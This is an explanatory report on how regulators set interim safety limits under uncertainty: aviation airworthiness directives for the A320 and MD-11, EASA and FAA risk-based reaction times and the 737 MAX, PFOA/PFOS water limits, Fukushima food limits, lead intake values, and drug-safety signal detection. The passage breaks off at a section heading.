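The directive covered the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which sends commands to the surfaces that control the aircraft's pitch and roll. EASA (2025) defined ELAC B L104 as "affected" and ELAC B L103+ as "serviceable". Before the next flight after the directive took effect, operators had to "replace or modify each affected ELAC with a serviceable ELAC", following Airbus's instructions. They could not reinstall L104. An aircraft that still needed the work could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do it.

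Airlines could fix their aircraft without waiting for an investigation. According to ch-aviation (2025), an airline data service, mechanics could reverse a recent software update on newer aircraft between flights, in a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The Indian airline IndiGo had fixed nearly all of its roughly 200 affected aircraft by the morning of 29 November without cancelling a flight. Wizz Air had finished its whole fleet by then.

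The FAA issued a matching directive on 28 November. EASA, which oversees the A320's design, had notified the FAA of the defect under an agreement between them. The FAA adopted EASA's text with a few exceptions, so it did not have to write its own technical requirements.

Speed led to some mistakes about which aircraft needed the work. Airbus revised its alert twice by 29 November, and American Airlines cut its count of affected aircraft from about 340 to 209 after Airbus clarified which ones were affected. EASA also found that it had defined the remedy too narrowly. Its emergency directive accepted only the L103+ computer, while the permanent replacement, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), also accepts later Airbus-approved versions.

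The FAA published its A320 order on 5 January 2026, 38 days after issuing it, and took comments until 19 February. Almost every A320 already had the fix by then, so consultation could do little for their operators. MD-11 owners had more to gain from commenting, since their aircraft were still grounded when the comment period closed and nobody had yet settled how to repair them.

### Doubts about the solar-radiation explanation

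Airbus said that solar radiation had corrupted the computer's data. But in July 2026 EASA still described a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation among its reasons. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question relied on software Thales was not responsible for (Hepher, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, 2025).

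Peter Ladkin, a specialist in computer system safety, was puzzled that EASA had told operators to replace or modify the computer, when FlightGlobal had described only a return to earlier software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing list post, he suggested two reasons the L104 version might be more vulnerable. Its hardware could be more sensitive to radiation than the L103+ hardware, or its software could contain a new instruction that corrupted data could trigger by mistake.

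Ladkin also doubted press reports that blamed neutrons. Years earlier, he had traced the standard claim that neutrons corrupt memory chips at altitude to a single experiment, in which a neutron beam hit half of a chip. More bits had flipped in one direction than in the other, which he would not expect from particles without an electric charge. He warned that he was writing partly from memory, and his argument is mostly about which particles do the damage, rather than whether radiation does any.

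EASA did not need to settle this question before acting. The order would work if the L104 version had the fault and the L103+ version did not, whichever particle was responsible. If both versions had it, airlines would only be replacing one vulnerable computer with another.

### Why aviation can act within days

The FAA had made most of the necessary arrangements before either emergency. It keeps a register of American aircraft and their owners, so it knew whom to contact. It also needed very few people to agree. An acting deputy director signed the published versions of both orders under powers delegated by the head of the agency, and the MD-11 order let one manager approve a method of inspection and repair.

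The manager could authorise a unit at Boeing to approve alternative repairs as well. This saves time, because Boeing knows the structure well and the FAA does not have to examine every repair itself. But Boeing had misjudged the bearing failures, so the arrangement depends on the FAA supervising the unit closely.

The order's narrow scope also helped, because airlines could check a model name or a computer's version against it and know whether it applied to them. Turkish Airlines found that only eight of its 177 Airbus narrow-body aircraft needed attention. An order covering every A320 would have been simpler to write, but it would have grounded thousands of aircraft that did not have the suspect computer.

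Aircraft also have an obvious safe state: parked on the ground. The FAA could remove the danger from the MD-11 by grounding it, even without understanding the danger. But grounding an aircraft can create risks for people who depend on it. ch-aviation counted seven DC-10s in active use in the United States when the FAA extended its order to the DC-10. Four belonged to 10 Tanker Air Carrier, which fights wildfires from the air, and one to Orbis, a charity that runs a flying eye hospital. The FAA could accept the risks of grounding so few aircraft more easily than those of grounding most of the country's firefighting fleet.

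The orders differed most in how they let aircraft return to service. A320 operators knew on the first day which computer they had to install, while MD-11 operators knew only who would have to approve a repair, and the FAA could not tell them when one would be ready. An agency can issue an order like the MD-11's almost immediately after an accident, but owners then have to decide whether to keep paying for aircraft that may not fly again. UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026, months before the FAA approved the repair.

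## Calculating how long a known defect may be tolerated

The A320 and MD-11 orders both stopped affected aircraft from making another ordinary flight. Most airworthiness directives instead let airlines keep flying aircraft with a known defect for weeks or months while mechanics work through the fleet. The reaction time is how long a known defect may remain uncorrected in service.

GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, a collection of rules and guidance for aircraft manufacturers, sets out the European method for calculating how long a known defect may be tolerated. The method gives each aircraft a lifetime allowance of extra risk and calculates how quickly a particular defect would use up its share of that allowance.

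### Deriving the reaction-time table

EASA's target for large airliners is no more than one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours from faults in the aircraft itself. A catastrophe usually means deaths and the loss of the aircraft. EASA assumes that a typical airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and 60,000 hours in its life. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Over 60,000 hours, the target allows a risk of 60,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.006.
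2. Three quarters of that covers the risk in the basic design. The remaining quarter, 0.0015, is for defects that nobody foresaw.
3. EASA assumes ten such defects in an aircraft's life, so each may use 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000.
4. Dividing 0.00015 by the defect's hourly rate of catastrophes gives the average reaction time in hours.

If a defect would cause *r* catastrophes per million flight hours, the reaction time is 150/*r* flight hours. At a rate of one per million, that is 150 flight hours, or 18 days for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. EASA rounds this to three weeks.

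| Catastrophes per million flight hours | Average reaction time | Calendar time | Average reaction time for a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,000 hours | 12 months | 2,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 1,500 hours | 6 months | 1,000 hours |
| 0.2 | 750 hours | 3 months | 500 hours |
| 0.5 | 300 hours | 6 weeks | 200 hours |
| 1 | 150 hours | 3 weeks | 100 hours |
| 2 | 75 hours | 9 days | 50 hours |

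The last row and last column follow from EASA's rules but are not in its own table. The last column reflects a separate limit for large fleets.

Some of the inputs are judgements. EASA notes that if an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk, its average risk would roughly double. It considered an increase of about a third over the design risk more acceptable, so it chose a quarter of the total. The figure of ten defects comes from an investigation that the guidance mentions but does not describe. The allowance also depends on the assumed lifetime. A slide presentation, *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, uses a life of 30,000 hours, which halves the allowance and would cut the 150 hours to 75.

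The reaction time is an average across the affected aircraft, not a deadline for the last one. If mechanics start at once and work at a steady pace, an average of 150 hours means the last aircraft waits about 300 hours.

### Two limits that override the table

The formula alone would let airlines tolerate a very dangerous defect for a short time. A defect that causes ten catastrophes per million hours could be tolerated for 15 hours. This would hardly change the aircraft's lifetime risk, but passengers on those flights would be in far more danger than usual. EASA therefore allows no ordinary flight with a defect that causes more than two catastrophes per million hours, which is 20 times the target. Fatal accidents from all other causes happen about once per million hours, so a defect at this limit adds twice that risk. Airlines must ground any aircraft above the limit, although EASA may authorise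 a flight without passengers to bring one back to base.

The other limit applies to the whole fleet. EASA caps the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet at 0.1 for the whole repair period. If each aircraft uses its full allowance of 0.00015, a fleet of 100 has about a 1.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, but in a fleet of 1,000 the expected number is 0.15, which exceeds the cap. The cap therefore shortens the reaction time for any fleet larger than 667 aircraft (0.1 divided by 0.00015). With a defect rate of one per million, 1,000 aircraft get 100 hours instead of 150, and 6,000 aircraft, the number that Airbus thought might need the A320 fix, would get about 17 hours, or two days' flying.

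The fleet cap protects the public by limiting the chance of a crash anywhere in the fleet, so a common aircraft type is repaired sooner than a rare one with the same defect. The cap does little to protect the individual passenger, whose risk on a given flight is the same whether the fleet has 60 aircraft or 6,000.

The time allowed also depends on which aircraft engineers include in the calculation. Suppose 10 aircraft in a fleet of 100 contain a bad part that would cause ten catastrophes per million hours. If nobody knows which ten, EASA lets engineers average the risk over the whole fleet. The average rate is then one catastrophe per million hours, which allows 150 hours to find and replace the parts. Once an airline identifies the ten aircraft, it has to ground them, because the rate for each is five times the limit for an ordinary flight.

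Before calculating how long a defect may be tolerated, engineers are supposed to reduce the danger with inspections, crew drills or restrictions on routes. They then estimate the remaining risk using "reasonably cautious assumptions". EASA calls the resulting time limit a theoretical maximum and does not want manufacturers to use it to delay a repair that they could make sooner without great expense or disruption.

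A manufacturer must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it, but EASA's guidance gives it another 30 days to supply a risk assessment. That is too long if airlines must correct the defect within three weeks, so EASA accepts immediate precautions until a better assessment is ready.

The table also assumes that a defect is equally likely to cause a failure in every hour of flight. This is wrong for parts that wear out, such as the MD-11 engine mounts with fatigue cracks. The presentation on wear-out describes an engine component whose hourly failure rate rises with its age to the power of 1.9. After 400 hours, it is about 14 times as likely to fail in the next hour as after 100. A single average rate would give airlines too long to replace the oldest and most dangerous components.

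### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The rate itself was in doubt for the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The crew could have disabled it by flipping two switches. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing and regulators had approved the design assuming that pilots would recognise and override a malfunction within a few seconds.

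The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November with instructions for crews on dealing with the malfunction, but it left the software unchanged. Its engineers then estimated the danger of leaving the software that way. They predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, as The Columbian reported. The analysis was dated 3 December, according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. It became public only a year later, when a House of Representatives committee released it.

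The 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS malfunctioned again, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The estimate came from the FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In its simplest form, the method multiplies four quantities:

- how often the fault occurs per flight hour
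- how many hours the fleet will fly
- the probability that the fault leads to a crash
- the average number of deaths in such a crash

For the 737 MAX, 2,921 deaths in 15.4 crashes works out at about 190 deaths per crash, or roughly everyone on board.

The figure of fifteen crashes covers decades of flying by thousands of aircraft. Suppose, using round numbers rather than the FAA's inputs, that the fleet would eventually include 5,000 aircraft, each flying 60,000 hours. Fifteen crashes in those 300 million flight hours is a rate of about 0.05 per million hours, half of EASA's target for all technical faults together. The European table would then allow an average of about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year. The fleet cap would not shorten this, because far fewer than 5,000 aircraft were in service at the time. On these figures, the European method would have let the 737 MAX keep flying well past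 the second crash.

American limits can be stricter. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft replacement for the 2011 edition, uses a guideline of three expected deaths during the repair period for aircraft with at least 150 people exposed. At 190 deaths per crash, that is about 0.016 expected crashes, compared with EASA's cap of 0.1. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach three expected deaths in about three months. For smaller aircraft, the draft's guideline is 0.02 "weighted events", where a crash that kills everyone exposed counts as one event.

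### How many crews would respond correctly?

On the same illustrative figures, the chance of another crash between the December analysis and 10 March was less than 2 per cent. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but it was also a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

The most doubtful input was the behaviour of the pilots. Suppose the estimate of 15.4 crashes assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a malfunction. It would then imply 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet, with one in 100 ending in a crash. Keeping the number of malfunctions the same and changing only the pilots' success rate gives very different reaction times:

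| Crews who respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Crashes per million flight hours | European reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.05 | nearly 12 months |
| 95 in 100 | 77 | 0.26 | 10 weeks |
| 90 in 100 | 154 | 0.51 | 5 weeks |
| 60 in 100 | 616 | 2.05 | none: ground the aircraft |

An engineer who thought 90 per cent was more realistic than 99 would have allowed five weeks instead of almost a year. That period, counted from the date of the analysis, would have ended in early January, two months before the second crash.

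There was already some evidence against a success rate of 99 per cent. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same malfunction on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. By December, two known malfunctions had therefore produced one crash. If only one crew in 100 failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash in two malfunctions would be about 2 per cent. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, and neither crew had received the instructions in the November directive. The FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had little basis for estimating by how much.

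Boeing had more evidence. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic majority staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and it assumed that pilots did not need to know that MCAS existed.

The FAA's defence of continued flight depended on treating the Lion Air crash as unusual, in which case a directive reminding crews what to do was a sensible response until the new software was ready. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told leaders of the House Transportation Committee that the accident was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own analysis, which had predicted about 15 crashes if the software stayed the same.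 Blaming the crew also makes little sense without asking how many other crews would have failed at the same task.

### What the FAA has changed

In December 2020, Congress ordered an outside review of TARAM. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* in 2022. It found that the FAA's guidance did not explain how managers should account for uncertainty in their decisions, and recommended that the method produce a range of plausible results as well as a single figure. The review made 13 recommendations, with timelines of 6 to 18 months, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The FAA replied that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was reviewing the report.

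The Flight Safety Foundation (2023) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general also criticised the FAA for using outdated risk guidance. According to HSToday, the FAA agreed to revise the handbook and to document how it reaches urgent safety decisions, such as grounding a fleet. Documentation matters because investigators cannot later judge a decision to keep aircraft flying if nobody recorded the reasons.

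The draft handbook deals with some of the problems that the 737 MAX exposed. When engineers have to rely on judgement, it recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for inputs such as human reliability, especially if the uncertainty is large or the possible harm severe. Engineers must also record the source of each figure and their confidence in it. If a fault has already caused an accident, they should normally assume that it will keep causing accidents at the rate seen so far. For the 737 MAX in December 2018, that would have meant starting from one crash in two known malfunctions and then justifying a more optimistic figure.

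The FAA draft tells engineers not to make deliberately cautious estimates, whereas EASA asks for reasonably cautious ones. The FAA argues that exaggerated risks could divert its limited staff from more serious defects. That is a good reason to use the same kind of estimate when ranking hundreds of defects, but a weaker one when deciding whether one potentially catastrophic defect can wait, because people may die before anyone can correct an estimate that is too low.

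### Precise answers from uncertain rates

Both methods give a precise-looking answer even when the defect rate is a guess. The decimal in an estimate of 15.4 crashes is meaningless if the pilots' failure rate could be ten times higher than assumed.

Choosing a figure in the middle of the plausible range does not solve this. Suppose engineers think a defect is equally likely to cause 0.1 or 10 catastrophes per million flight hours. A middle figure of one per million, ten times the low rate and a tenth of the high one, gives a reaction time of 150 hours. But the expected number of catastrophes depends on the average of the two rates, which is about five per million. That is more than twice EASA's limit for an ordinary flight, so airlines should ground the aircraft.

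More flying would help show which rate was right. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a catastrophe would make the higher rate implausible. But 400 aircraft would need about three months to fly those hours, and their passengers would bear the risk in the meantime. Engineers can often gather evidence more safely by testing pilots in a simulator or inspecting parts on the ground.

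## Setting an interim limit while the evidence is incomplete

Doubts about a chemical's safety can last for decades, while engineers can often settle a doubt about an aircraft part within months. Harm from a chemical may take years to appear, and researchers may not deliberately give people harmful doses to test for it. Regulators therefore set interim limits, which can turn out tighter or looser than the permanent ones.

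### Calculating a limit from poor data

Toxicologists often start from the highest dose that caused no harmful effect in an animal experiment or, if every dose caused one, the lowest dose tested. They divide that dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the experiment could not show. The usual factors are 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Further factors of up to 10 apply if the experiment found no harmless dose, if it was too short, or if important kinds of study are missing.

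The result is the reference dose, the amount a person could probably take in every day for life without appreciable harm. The factors of 10 are conventions rather than measurements, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes a reference dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of 10.

PFOA, a chemical once widely used to make nonstick coatings, is an example. EPA's *Drinking Water Health Advisory for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2016) relied on an experiment in which pregnant mice swallowed PFOA. Even the lowest dose delayed bone formation in their pups and caused early puberty in the males. People get rid of PFOA much more slowly than mice do, so EPA used a model of blood concentrations to convert the lowest dose into an equivalent human dose of 5,300 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

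EPA divided this by 300. A factor of 3 covered the remaining differences between mice and people, 10 covered human variation, and another 10 allowed for the experiment's failure to find a harmless dose. This gave a reference dose of about 20 nanograms per kilogram per day. EPA allotted a fifth of that to drinking water, leaving the rest for food, dust and other sources. A breastfeeding woman who drinks a lot of water takes in about 0.054 litres per kilogram of body weight per day, so the concentration in her water could be up to 20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.054, or 74 nanograms per litre. EPA rounded this to 70 nanograms per litre, which is 70 parts per trillion (ppt).

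A new study can move such a limit in either direction. Toxicologists apply the factor of 10 for the missing harmless dose on the assumption that a tenth of the lowest tested dose would be harmless. If a new experiment found no effect at half the lowest tested dose, they could drop the factor, and the limit would rise fivefold. If the effects disappeared only at a fiftieth of that dose, the limit would fall to a fifth of its old value, even without the factor.

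### PFOA and PFOS from 2009 to 2022

PFOA and the related chemical PFOS, which is used in stain repellents and firefighting foam, belong to a large family of chemicals known as PFAS. Both break down very slowly and stay in the human body for years. EPA first set provisional advisories for them in January 2009, at 400 ppt for PFOA and 200 ppt for PFOS, after contaminated sewage sludge turned up on farmland in Alabama. It based the PFOA advisory on enlarged livers in mice and the PFOS advisory on changes in thyroid hormones and cholesterol in monkeys. The advisories covered short-term exposure and, like those that followed, were not legally binding.

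In May 2016, EPA replaced its earlier advisories for PFOA and PFOS with a lifetime advisory of 70 parts per trillion for the two combined, according to its *PFOA & PFOS Drinking Water Health Advisories* (2016). The main new evidence was that low doses harmed developing animals. About 1 per cent of the water systems tested had results above the new level. The advisory was not enforceable, but the Department of Defense told The Intercept that it would use it to assess risks from its own past contamination, according to *With New PFOA Drinking Water Advisory* (2016).

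The next revision, EPA's *Lifetime Drinking Water Health Advisories for Four Perfluoroalkyl Substances* (June 2022), was far larger and cut the values to 0.004 ppt for PFOA and 0.02 ppt for PFOS. The new calculation used data from people instead of mice. Researchers had measured PFOA in the blood of five-year-olds and found that those with more of it had fewer tetanus antibodies at age seven, despite vaccination.

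| Step in the PFOA calculation | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose (nanograms per kg per day) | 5,300 | 0.015 |
| Factor for animals to humans | 3 | 1 |
| Factor for human variation | 10 | 10 |
| Factor for finding no harmless dose | 10 | 1 |
| Factor for missing studies | 1 | 1 |
| Reference dose (nanograms per kg per day) | 20 | 0.0015 |
| Water drunk (litres per kg per day) | 0.054 | 0.0701 |
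| Share of exposure allotted to water | 20% | 20% |
| Advisory (ppt) | 70 | 0.004 |

With human data available, EPA dropped two uncertainty factors, a change that alone would have raised the limit thirtyfold. But the starting dose was about 350,000 times lower, so the advisory limit fell by a factor of 17,500. EPA kept the share of exposure allotted to water at 20 per cent because it still lacked the data to calculate it.

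Not all of this evidence was new. The antibody study dated from 2012, and the 2016 advisory had already listed weaker responses to vaccines among the effects associated with PFOA. An analysis in 2018 gave EPA a dose to calculate from. The change therefore came partly from EPA's decision to base its limit on the human study. EPA had reason to hesitate, because an association does not prove that PFOA weakened the response, and a child with fewer antibodies does not necessarily fall ill.

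EPA's *Interim Drinking Water Health Advisory* (2022) explains that the value was interim because its inputs were still drafts. The agency's Science Advisory Board had generally supported the draft conclusions but wanted more analysis. EPA judged that health officials needed the information before the review ended. The American Chemistry Council (2022), an industry association, asked a federal appeals court to review the advisories the month after EPA issued them.

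The review led EPA to propose a reference dose for PFOA of 0.03 nanograms per kilogram per day in 2023, 20 times the interim one. With the same assumptions about drinking water, that would have given an advisory of about 0.09 ppt. An error of that size would matter a great deal for most limits, but here both advisory levels were too low to measure.

### What utilities could do with an unmeasurable limit

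EPA's national testing programme required laboratories to report PFOA reliably down to 4 ppt, a thousand times the 2022 advisory level. A utility that detected no PFOA therefore could not tell whether its water met the advisory, and any amount it could reliably detect was far above that level. The advisory also did not help officials decide whom to assist first, because water at 5 ppt and water at 500 ppt both exceeded it.

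Utilities could still act on what they could measure. *EPA Releases Updated Interim PFOA and PFOS Health Advisories* (2022), from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), described interim values as levels above which EPA wanted action to reduce exposure. A utility that detected PFOA could test more often, tell its customers, switch to a cleaner well or mix in water from one. It could also install activated carbon, ion exchange or high-pressure membranes, all of which remove PFOA. In practice, a utility could know it had a problem only at 4 ppt or above, and the advisory mainly indicated that lower levels were better.

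### The enforceable limits and their delay

In April 2024, EPA set enforceable limits of 4.0 ppt each for PFOA and PFOS. It also set a health goal of zero for both, because it now considered them likely to cause cancer in humans. American law requires the enforceable limit to be as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account, and 4 ppt was about the lowest level laboratories could measure reliably. The permanent limit for PFOA was 1,000 times the interim advisory level, even though EPA had become more concerned about cancer. The advisory considered only health, but a limit that utilities are legally required to meet must also be measurable.

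The 2024 rule also covered four other PFAS and gave utilities until April 2029 to comply. In May 2025, under a new administration, EPA announced that it would keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but delay them by two years, and would withdraw the other four. It then asked a federal appeals court to strike down those four, but in January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

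EPA published both changes as proposals in May 2026, for procedural and practical reasons rather than toxicological ones. It proposed withdrawing the four standards on the grounds that it had broken the law by proposing them before it had finally decided to regulate the chemicals. To justify the delay, EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) cites a rise of more than 20 per cent in the price of construction materials in a year, a shortage of qualified operators, and a survey in which fewer than half of utilities were confident that they could pay for improvements through their charges.

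A utility would have to apply for the delay, and could do so only where the state had not yet taken over enforcement of the limits. If its water contained 12 ppt or more of either chemical, it would also have to take interim measures such as supplying filters or alternative water, though EPA acknowledged that these might not bring the water below 12 ppt. EPA proposed to treat two more years of exposure below that level as a risk, but not an "unreasonable" one, noting that existing state limits were in a similar range. The 12 ppt figure would therefore serve as another interim limit, set at three times the permanent limit.

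The appeals court heard arguments about the 2024 rule on 18 September 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* said the PFOA and PFOS limits would probably survive but the others might not. Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2029 deadline still stood.

### Why Japan's interim food limits were the looser ones

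After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan needed limits on radioactivity in food within days. On 17 March, six days after the earthquake, the health ministry adopted provisional values that the Nuclear Safety Commission had already worked out for emergencies. The limits for radioactive caesium were 500 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg) in vegetables, grain, meat, eggs and fish, and 200 Bq/kg in milk and drinking water. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

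The commission had designed these values to keep a person's dose from caesium in food below 5 millisieverts a year. An adult who ate a kilogram of food containing 500 Bq/kg of caesium-137 every day for a year would receive about 2.4 millisieverts, about the same as the average person receives each year from natural radiation.

On 1 April 2012, the ministry cut the caesium limit to 100 Bq/kg in general foods, 50 in milk and infant food, and 10 in drinking water. It now aimed to keep the dose from food and water to no more than 1 millisievert a year, in line with international food guidelines. After setting aside a share of that dose for drinking water, it assumed that half of the remaining diet was contaminated and calculated a limit for each age group. Teenage boys, who eat the most, had the lowest limit, 120 Bq/kg, which the ministry rounded down to 100. The new limit applied to rice and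 beef six months later.

Japan made its limit on caesium in food five times stricter after a year because a strict limit would by then cause less disruption, not because caesium had been found to be more dangerous. In March 2011, the earthquake and tsunami had disrupted food supplies and laboratories could test few samples, so a limit of 100 Bq/kg could have removed food that people needed. A year later, contamination had fallen, farmers had taken countermeasures and laboratories could test far more samples. A higher dose is also easier to accept for one year than for a lifetime.

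The ministry said that food within the old limits had been generally safe and that it was tightening them to provide further safety and reassurance. A government survey of food on sale in late 2011 estimated the yearly dose from caesium in Fukushima at about 0.02 millisieverts, far below either target. The tighter limits therefore probably brought little benefit to most people, although anyone who relied on contaminated local produce had more to gain. Several countries restricted or banned imports of Japanese food rather than rely on Japan's limits.

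Japan's interim food limits were binding and had to leave people with enough to eat. The EPA's 2022 advisories were not binding, so the EPA could set them without considering whether utilities could comply. An interim limit that accounts for feasibility is likely to be looser than the permanent one if compliance gets easier with time.

### Tolerable intakes and the withdrawal of the value for lead

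The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives also evaluates contaminants. For those that accumulate in the body, such as lead, it may set a provisional tolerable weekly intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person could take in each week for life without appreciable risk. The committee calls this intake "tolerable" because contaminants serve no purpose in food, and "provisional" because reliable evidence on low doses is often scarce. A weekly limit suits these substances because they build up slowly, so one day's excess makes little difference.

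The committee first set a limit for lead in 1972, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per week. It halved this for infants and children in 1986 and for everyone else in 1993. In 2010 it reviewed newer studies and estimated that intake at the 25-microgram limit was associated with a loss of at least 3 IQ points in children and a rise of about 3 millimetres of mercury in adults' systolic blood pressure.

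The committee withdrew its limit for lead intake and did not replace it. The studies showed no threshold below which lead was harmless, so any new limit would have wrongly implied that intakes below it were safe. An uncertainty factor could not solve this, because dividing a harmful dose by 10 or 100 reduces the harm without necessarily removing it.

The committee published estimates of the harm at different doses. A daily intake of about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram, a twelfth of the old value, was associated with an average loss of half an IQ point. Governments could use these estimates to compare the benefits of reducing lead in different foods, but each government had to decide how much loss to accept. Limits on lead in particular foods stayed in force, and the international food standards body later lowered many of them to levels that producers could achieve.

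### Stop, restrict or continue with monitoring

While a review is under way, a regulator can stop an activity, restrict it, or let it continue and monitor the results. Suppose that a chemical, if it is harmful at all, does 100 units of harm a year. Stopping its use costs 30 units a year and prevents all the harm. Restricting it costs 5 units and prevents half the harm, while monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents none until the review is finished. The expected yearly total, adding the cost to the probable harm, depends on how likely the chemical is to be harmful:

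| Probability that it is harmful | Stop | Restrict | Continue with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| 60% | 30 | 35 | 61 |

On these figures, monitoring is best below a probability of 8 per cent, restriction between 8 and 50 per cent, and stopping above 50 per cent. A regulator needs to know only which of these ranges the probability falls in.

The table weights all losses equally, although some are permanent. A factory can usually restart, but a child does not regain lost IQ points after exposure to lead ends. If the regulator counts irreversible harm double, restriction becomes the best choice at 4 per cent and stopping at 25 per cent. Stopping can also do permanent damage, for example if a farm goes bankrupt during a ban on its crops.

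Waiting costs more the longer the review lasts. At a probability of 20 per cent, restriction costs 15 units over one year and 75 over five, so paying for a faster study may be worthwhile. If the review will end soon, supplying bottled water may be a better precaution than building a treatment plant, which costs about the same whether the review takes one year or ten.

Continuing with monitoring is safer when the monitoring can detect harm early enough to prevent more of it. Drinking water tests can show where people need protection, but they measure exposure, not harm. EPA's national survey of 2013 to 2015 also could not detect PFOA below 20 ppt.

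### Interim values that stay and interim values that lapse

An interim value can become permanent because nobody has to replace it. EPA's 2009 advisories were for short-term exposure, yet remained in place for more than seven years. *Teflon Chemical Unsafe At Small Doses*, by the environmental advocacy group EWG, counted 94 public water systems with PFOA in 27 states, all with concentrations well below the 2009 level. A utility could reasonably have found that reassuring, although EPA was already working on a stricter value. The "provisional" intake for lead lasted, with revisions, for 38 years.

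The opposite failure is for a limit to expire without a replacement, as a US emergency workplace standard can if no permanent rule is ready after six months. The protection then ends even though the hazard is no better understood. Withdrawing the lead value was less serious because limits on individual foods remained. It also had a scientific reason, whereas a limit with a fixed expiry date may lapse simply because the review is late.

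If an interim limit expires at a deadline and an older, looser limit returns, companies that oppose the interim limit gain by slowing the review. If the interim limit instead stays in force until someone replaces it, its supporters gain from delay. Regulators can reduce both incentives by setting an exit condition, such as the completion of a named study, together with a date by which they must decide and a limit that applies if they do not.

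The 4 ppt standard would apply when EPA's proposed exemption ended in April 2031. The 2024 rule had already used a two-year extension to set the compliance deadline in 2029, and states could delay compliance again by granting further exemptions to individual utilities after 2031.

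## Matching the response to the evidence: drug warnings, restrictions and withdrawals

When a drug turns out to have a new hazard, a regulator can monitor it, add a sentence to the prescribing information, add a boxed warning, limit who may take the drug, suspend it or withdraw it permanently. Regulators often make this choice after many thousands of people have taken the drug, because the trials run before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm.

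### How reports reveal what trials miss

Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people. If it causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases. Trials also tend to leave out the frailest patients, and they may last only months even if patients will take the drug for years.

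Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after approval. The reports do not show how many people took a drug without trouble, so nobody can work out from them what share of users it harmed. Analysts can still check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the UK medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Suppose a database contains these reports:

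| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio is [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)], which here is 0.04 / 0.01, or 4. Liver failure therefore makes up four times as large a share of the reports about drug X as of the other reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2. Drug X meets all four criteria for a signal in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a lower confidence limit above 1, and a result of at least 4 on a chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected by chance.

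If doctors reported only a tenth of all events, equally for every drug, the ratio would stay at 4 because the missing reports cancel out. But if a news story led doctors to report 20 more cases of liver failure with drug X, the ratio would rise to 7.7, although the drug was no more dangerous. An older drug known for causing liver failure can also hide a signal. If it added 2,000 reports of liver failure to the comparison row, the ratio for drug X would fall to about 1.4, and analysts would probably overlook the signal.

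A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* treats such results as hypotheses, not as measures of absolute risk or proof of cause. The method also works badly for events that are common even without the drug. A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy young patient may suspect a new drug, but few would suspect a painkiller when a 65-year-old has a heart attack. Detecting such harm requires a comparison group.

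### The ladder of responses

American and European regulators have similar options, with different legal tests:

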